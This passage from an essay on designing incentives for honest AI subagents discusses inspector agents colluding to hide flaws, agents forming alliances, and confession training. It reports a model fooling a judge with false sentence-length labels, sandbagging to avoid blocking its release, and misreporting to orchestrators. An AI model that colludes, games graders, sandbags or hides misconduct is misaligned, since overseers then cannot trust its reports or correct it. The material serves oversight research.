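| A flaw | 1 | 0.78 |
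| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.33 |

If approval is worth 1 point to each agent, the orchestrator can multiply all the scores by five. An agent that hides a flaw then loses 1.1 points and gains 1 from approval, so it does better by reporting the flaw.

If both agents always report that they found nothing, each earns an average of 4.9 points, including the value of approval, compared with 3.8 if both are honest. A selfish agent would break this deal, because it could earn 5 points by reporting a flaw when the other doesn't. Copies that care about their combined reward would keep to it, and the orchestrator would approve every flawed program.

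Agents can form alliances without being told to. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, three agents queued for cheap computing time, and an agent that had just finished a job could move another to the front. When this was free, the first and third agents tended to help each other, and the second ran out of cheap time before it could finish. One agent wrote: "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." These agents could see one another's moves, but copies of the same model might not need to in order to coordinate a false report, since they are likely to give the same false answer to the same question.

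Occasional checks can make such a deal unprofitable. If the orchestrator thoroughly tests one approved program in 20, it will catch the colluding inspectors in one round in 40, so a penalty above 42 points each would be enough. The orchestrator could also choose peers from different model families, which are less likely to share the same blind spots. In Mao and colleagues' tests, when all four subagents had answered, the orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24% of tasks after a correction from a model in the same family, but in only 3.3% after one from another family.

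### Rewarding confessions

Developers can also reward an agent for admitting its own misconduct. In an experiment in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking gave an answer, then wrote a separate confession that listed the instructions it should have followed and said whether it had followed them. A second model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score never affected the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a test could therefore keep the reward for its answer and get an additional reward for admitting that it cheated.

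In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The description suggests that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If so, the model failed to confess in more than 4.4% of the cases where it misbehaved. For example, if it misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, it failed to confess in 22% of those.

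*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward for confessing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If it then denies cheating, it might have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But if it can explain exactly how it cheated, the judge can verify this more than half the time, so the model can expect more reward for confessing than for denying.

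One of OpenAI's experiments supports this. The model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and a judge that was bad at counting graded both the text and its confession. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Yet its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures.

This misconduct was easy to prove once the model pointed it out, but subtler misconduct may be harder to prove. If the judge accepts a false "nothing went wrong" 90% of the time and recognises an honest admission 80% of the time, then by the same argument, the model does better by lying. A capable model could also confess to something minor and leave out something serious.

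OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The results were weaker for sandbagging, in which the model deliberately answered wrongly to avoid a score that would block its release. After confession training, it more often failed to confess fully to this. Barak and colleagues found that it usually admitted giving wrong answers without saying why, and the reason is what a safety evaluator most needs to know.

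Some models also confess to things they probably haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about habits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four such habits in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some admissions may have been accurate, since ordinary models do invent citations. But when misconduct is rare, false confessions can outnumber true ones. For example, if 5% of subagents misbehave and nearly all of them confess, only about one confession in five is true when 20% of the innocent subagents also confess. The share of true confessions rises to about two in three when only 2.5% of the innocent subagents confess.

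Confession training resembles a safe harbour with complete forgiveness, so it doesn't discourage misconduct. It also depends on developers keeping the reward for confessing separate from the reward for the task. An orchestrator will discard a subagent's work if the subagent admits to cheating. If developers later train the model on whether orchestrators accepted its work, confessing will lower its reward, and the model may learn to stop confessing. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the two more strictly by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off during ordinary work. Training the reporter then can't change how the model does its tasks, but the developer still has to keep the reports from counting against the model.

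### How subagents differ from companies

Several obstacles that limit a regulator matter less to an orchestrator and the people who train its subagents. A company can't pay more than it owns. Bergemann and colleagues point out that raising an AI agent's reward need not cost money, and that the reward has no fixed limit. Developers can therefore impose training penalties equivalent to fines that would bankrupt a company, though extreme rewards may make training unstable.

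An orchestrator can also check a report against the subagent's log, which can prove that the subagent opened a file but not that it reported honestly what it thought of the contents. Rauba and colleagues note that subagents often write their explanations after the fact, and that their reasoning may become harder to read if models stop reasoning in words.

An orchestrator can also easily repeat a task. If each run has an independent 30% chance of missing a flaw, three runs will all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But repetition may not help at all if the runs share a blind spot.

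An orchestrator can also use its control over tools to encourage honest reports. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models a designer that can't see what an agent wants but can control what it may do, and can make future permissions depend on present behaviour. An orchestrator might let a subagent read files at first and change them only after its reports have passed several checks. But if the subagent wants that permission for its own purposes, its incentive to be honest may end once it gets it.

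The main disadvantage is that nobody can be sure what an AI agent wants, whereas a regulator can assume that a company wants money and estimate how it will respond to a fine. Zhou and colleagues' mechanism subtracts the benefit of being chosen, which works only if the designer knows the size of that benefit. When the estimate was off by 5%, Audited Pivot Scoring chose the right agents in only 46.5% of rounds, and the simpler rule in about 15%.

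An orchestrator can estimate such a benefit by repeatedly running Zhou and colleagues' first experiment on its own subagents and measuring how much their stated confidence changes with the payoff. A regulator can't do this with a company, because the company would remember the first question. The estimate is reliable only if the subagents can't tell the test from ordinary work.
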